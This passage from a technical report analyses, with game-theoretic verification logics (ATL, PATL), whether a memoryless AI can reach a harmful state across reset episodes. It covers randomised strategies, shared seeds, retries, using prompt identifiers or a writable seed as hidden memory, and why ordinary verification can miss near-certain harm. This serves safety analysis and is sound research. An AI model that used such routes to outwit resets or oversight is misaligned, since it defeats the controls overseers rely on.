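In the two-episode model, suppose an instance that sees a fresh episode plays x with probability p. With independent sampling, the AI reaches *bad* if it draws x at q1 and y at q2. This happens with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. With a shared seed, the AI follows either "always x" or "always y". Neither policy reaches *bad*, so the probability of harm is 0 for every p. With perfect recall, the probability of harm is 1.

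The same difference appears when copies act at the same time. Suppose two copies cause harm if they attack different servers, and each picks the first of two servers with probability p. If they sample independently, they succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. With a shared seed they always pick the same server, so they never succeed. Tewolde and colleagues give a harmless example in which the designer wants the copies to differ. A system recommends content on many phones that cannot communicate during the day, and its developer wants to learn what users like. A deterministic policy teaches the developer very little because it shows everyone the same content. Tewolde and colleagues call the remedy a mixed strategy, but in this report's terms it must be a behavioural strategy, because a single draw shared by all the phones would again show everyone the same content.

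A shared seed protects against harm only if no other randomness reaches the AI. If each prompt contains an unpredictable identifier, for example, the AI can play x when the identifier is even and y when it is odd, which again leads to *bad* with probability 1/4. The AI must also be unable to change the seed, because an instance could otherwise use it to store information that survives the reset.

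How well random choice replaces memory depends on the plan. Lenny, who has to switch from L to R halfway through, wins about one 20-round game in a million. Vester's waiting game is easier to win by luck, because all the required actions except the last are the same. A player who has to wait 1,024 times and then go does best by going with probability 1/1,024 in each round after the opening. This succeeds about once in 2,800 attempts, while a player with ten bits of memory always succeeds.

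### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) gave the best-known example of this kind in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver passes two intersections that look the same, and at the second he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. The payoff is 0 for leaving the road at the first intersection, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for never leaving.

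A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1, so the best fixed choice pays 1. If he continues with probability c at each intersection, he leaves at the second with probability c(1 − c) and never leaves with probability c². His expected payoff is

4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

The expected payoff is highest at c = 2/3, where its derivative, 4 − 6c, is 0 and the payoff is 4/3. A driver with recall would get 4. Randomly drawing one policy for the whole journey doesn't help, because the expected payoff is then an average of 0 and 1. The two-episode model has the same structure, with x for continuing and y for exiting, but it gives a payoff of 1 only for exiting at the second intersection.

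*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* includes a version with three decision points, in which the agent gets 10 for continuing twice and then exiting, 1 for never exiting, and 0 otherwise. If the agent continues with probability c at each point, its expected payoff is c³ + 10c²(1 − c). The best fixed choice again yields 1, but continuing with probability 20/27 yields about 1.83. By contrast, Tewolde and colleagues note that a single agent with perfect recall never has a strict reason to randomise.

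The driver's plan can look wrong once he is on the road. Suppose he plans to always continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to give him 2 on average, more than the 1 he expects from continuing. But if he makes "exit" his rule, he leaves at the first intersection and gets 0.

This conflict disappears at c = 2/3. The driver always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so if he weights each by how often he visits it, he believes he is at the first with probability 3/5. Exiting now has an expected payoff of 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing has an expected payoff of 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

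### When the AI can try again

In the two-episode model, a wrong action triggers an alarm that halts the system, so the AI gets only one attempt. Suppose instead that triggering the component with nothing in place does nothing, and planting a second time removes it:

| State | Next state after x | Next state after y |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | q2 | q1 |
| q2 | q1 | bad |

The AI still has no memory, and q1 and q2 both look to it like a fresh episode. If it samples its choices independently, with any p strictly between 0 and 1, it now reaches *bad* with probability 1. From either state, its chance of reaching *bad* within the next two episodes is at least some fixed positive number, so the probability that it has still not reached *bad* shrinks towards 0 as the episodes continue.

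Let E₁ and E₂ be the average number of episodes it needs from q1 and q2. Each decision takes one episode, so

E₁ = 1 + pE₂ + (1 − p)E₁ and E₂ = 1 + pE₁.

Solving these equations gives E₁ = (1 + p)/(p(1 − p)). At p = 1/2, the AI takes 6 episodes on average to reach *bad*, compared with 2 for an AI with perfect recall. It gets there within 4 episodes half the time, within 10 episodes 86% of the time, and within 20 episodes 98% of the time. Making the dangerous action rare only delays the harm. If the AI plays y in one episode out of 1,000, the average rises to about 2,000 episodes, but a widely used system may run that many quickly.

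| How the AI chooses | Probability of *bad* with the alarm | Probability of *bad* with retries |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed policy | 0 | 0 |
| One random draw of a policy for all episodes | 0 | 0 |
| A new random draw in each episode | at most 1/4 | 1 |
| Perfect recall | 1 | 1 |

This change does not show up in ordinary ATL. Under ir, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad is still false at s, because "always x" moves play back and forth between q1 and q2 and "always y" keeps it at q1. Allowing random strategies would not make the formula true, because ATL requires the goal to hold on every path in the outcome set, including the path on which the AI draws y forever. The probability of drawing y n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to 0, so this path still counts even though it has probability zero. Kurpiewski and colleagues note that one can apply ordinary ATL to a model with random transitions by ignoring the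 probabilities and treating every transition with positive probability as possible. The verdict "the AI cannot force harm" is then correct in ATL's sense, even though harm is practically certain.

### Probabilistic ATL

Probabilistic ATL (PATL) replaces "on every path" with a probability. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≥d γ means the agents in A have a joint strategy that makes γ true with probability at least d, whatever the other agents do. In the two-episode model, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩^≥1/4 F bad is true at s for memoryless random strategies, but the formula is false if the threshold is any higher. With retries, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩^≥1 F bad is true.

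In *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies* (2024), Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues study PATL for agents with imperfect information and no memory, in models whose transitions may also be random. A strategy assigns probabilities to the actions, and uniformity requires the same probabilities in states that the agent cannot tell apart. The opponents may again use any strategy. Once the coalition has fixed a memoryless strategy, the opponents gain nothing from memory, but their best reply may depend on parts of the state that they cannot see.

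PATL can also express probabilistic guarantees in games where neither side can force its goal. In the one-round server game, ordinary ATL gives neither the AI nor the human any guarantee. With random choice, the most the AI can guarantee is harm with probability 1/2, by attacking at random, and the most the human can guarantee is safety with probability 1/2, by guarding at random.

Similarly, an AI that picks one of 1,000 codes at random at the same moment as the operator enters one causes harm with probability 0.999, although ordinary ATL establishes only that it cannot force harm. If the AI picks its code one step earlier, the code becomes part of the state, and in PATL the operator's strategy can depend on it. Under PATL's semantics, the operator can then enter the matching code every time, even without ever seeing the AI's code. This convention could badly mislead an analyst who wants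 to show that the AI is unlikely to cause harm.

Random choice also reduces what a human can learn by watching a memoryless AI. In the server game with a rehearsal, remembering the AI's choice still protects the human if the AI draws one policy for both rounds. If the AI draws a server each round with equal probability, the human learns nothing about the real attack from the rehearsal and is right only half the time.

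The defender can use randomness in the same way. In an example by Belardinelli and colleagues, Ann guards one of two eastern zones of a forest, Bob guards one of two western zones, and Carol attacks. If Ann and Bob follow fixed rules without memory, Carol can find an unguarded zone and attack it again whenever the situation recurs. If they choose at random, she cannot rely on what she has seen.

### What a program can check

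Random transitions do not raise the worst-case complexity of model checking when strategies are deterministic and memoryless. In *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments*, Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2023) prove that checking PATL with such strategies is Δ2P-complete, like checking ordinary ATL under ir. The algorithm guesses a strategy, as it does for ATL, then merges the opponents into one agent and computes the probabilities. The same group's 2024 paper shows that checking the larger language PATL* with these strategies is PSPACE-complete.

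A program cannot try all random strategies because there are infinitely many, so the 2024 paper turns the question into one about real numbers. In the two-episode model, let r₁ and r₂ be the probabilities of reaching *bad* from q1 and q2. The program has to decide whether some p between 0 and 1 satisfies

r₂ = 1 − p, r₁ = p·r₂ and r₁ ≥ d.

The same p appears in both equations because q1 and q2 look alike. Algorithms for statements of this kind give an upper bound of EXPTIME for PATL. The bound falls to PSPACE if there is only one agent or if every coalition in the formula contains all agents or none. The paper leaves open the complexity of PATL* with random memoryless strategies.

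When a game has loops, its probability equations can have more than one solution, although the paper treats the solution as unique. In the retry variant, the equation for q1 is r₁ = p·r₂ + (1 − p)r₁. At p = 0 this reduces to r₁ = r₁, so r₁ = 1 is a solution even though the AI never leaves q1. A program can avoid the error by setting the probability to 0 wherever the chosen strategies make the goal unreachable, which should leave the upper bounds intact.

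The retry variant is also a counterexample to a step in the paper's proof that the problem is Δ2P-hard. The step is that if a random strategy succeeds with probability 1, so does every deterministic strategy that uses only actions the random one may choose. In the retry variant, the random strategy succeeds, but "always x" and "always y" both fail. The step does hold in Jamroga and Dix's game about a logic puzzle, where the verifier never sees the same observation twice in a play, so the problem is at least NP-hard. Whether Δ2P-hardness also follows depends on whether observations never repeat in the larger construction that the proof relies on.

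For agents with limited memory, *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) reports that deciding whether a random strategy can reach a goal with probability 1 is NP-complete. For an arbitrary probability threshold, the problem is NP-complete with deterministic strategies but complete for the *existential theory of the reals* with random ones. This class covers questions about whether some real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities, and it lies between NP and PSPACE. Tewolde and colleagues explain that part of the difficulty is that the best strategy may require irrational probabilities, which a program cannot write as fractions. An irrational probability also appears in the retry variant when the aim is to reach *bad* as fast as possible. The best choice is p = √2 − 1, which takes about 5.8 episodes on average.

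Belardinelli and colleagues cite a result by Huang, Su and Zhang (2012) that checking PATL* formulas is undecidable for agents with perfect recall and imperfect information, meaning that no algorithm can check every formula, even if there is only one agent. The method that works for a single agent in ordinary ATL tracks only which states are possible. When transitions are random, it also matters how likely each state is, and infinitely many combinations of probabilities can arise. A cautious modeller who assumes that a single AI has perfect recall therefore loses the general decision procedure when the world is random rather than deterministic.

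Limiting memory restores decidability, and *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* shows that it does so even if the modeller knows the transition probabilities only approximately. If each probability may be wrong by up to a fixed amount, checking PATL with deterministic finite-memory strategies for the coalition is in Σ2P. In one of the paper's examples, two companies each either treat their wastewater or discharge it into a river. When water quality is normal, one company can ensure high quality at the next step with probability 1/2 by treating its own water. This guarantee fails if the true probability may be 0.05 lower. Small errors can likewise change the verdict whenever the probability is close to the threshold, as with 1/4 in the two-episode model.

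Tools for random memoryless strategies are at an early stage. Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026) report the first practical verification with such strategies in *Towards Probabilistic Strategic Timed CTL*. In their example, a controller has to let two particular trains through a tunnel before a deadline, with probability at least 0.8. Some random memoryless strategies can do this, but no deterministic one can. The researchers represented the probability of each action as a parameter in PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. With four trains, the check took between 0.4 and 493 seconds, depending on the deadline. With five, it took 849 seconds for a deadline of 30 time units and ran out of memory for a deadline of 100.
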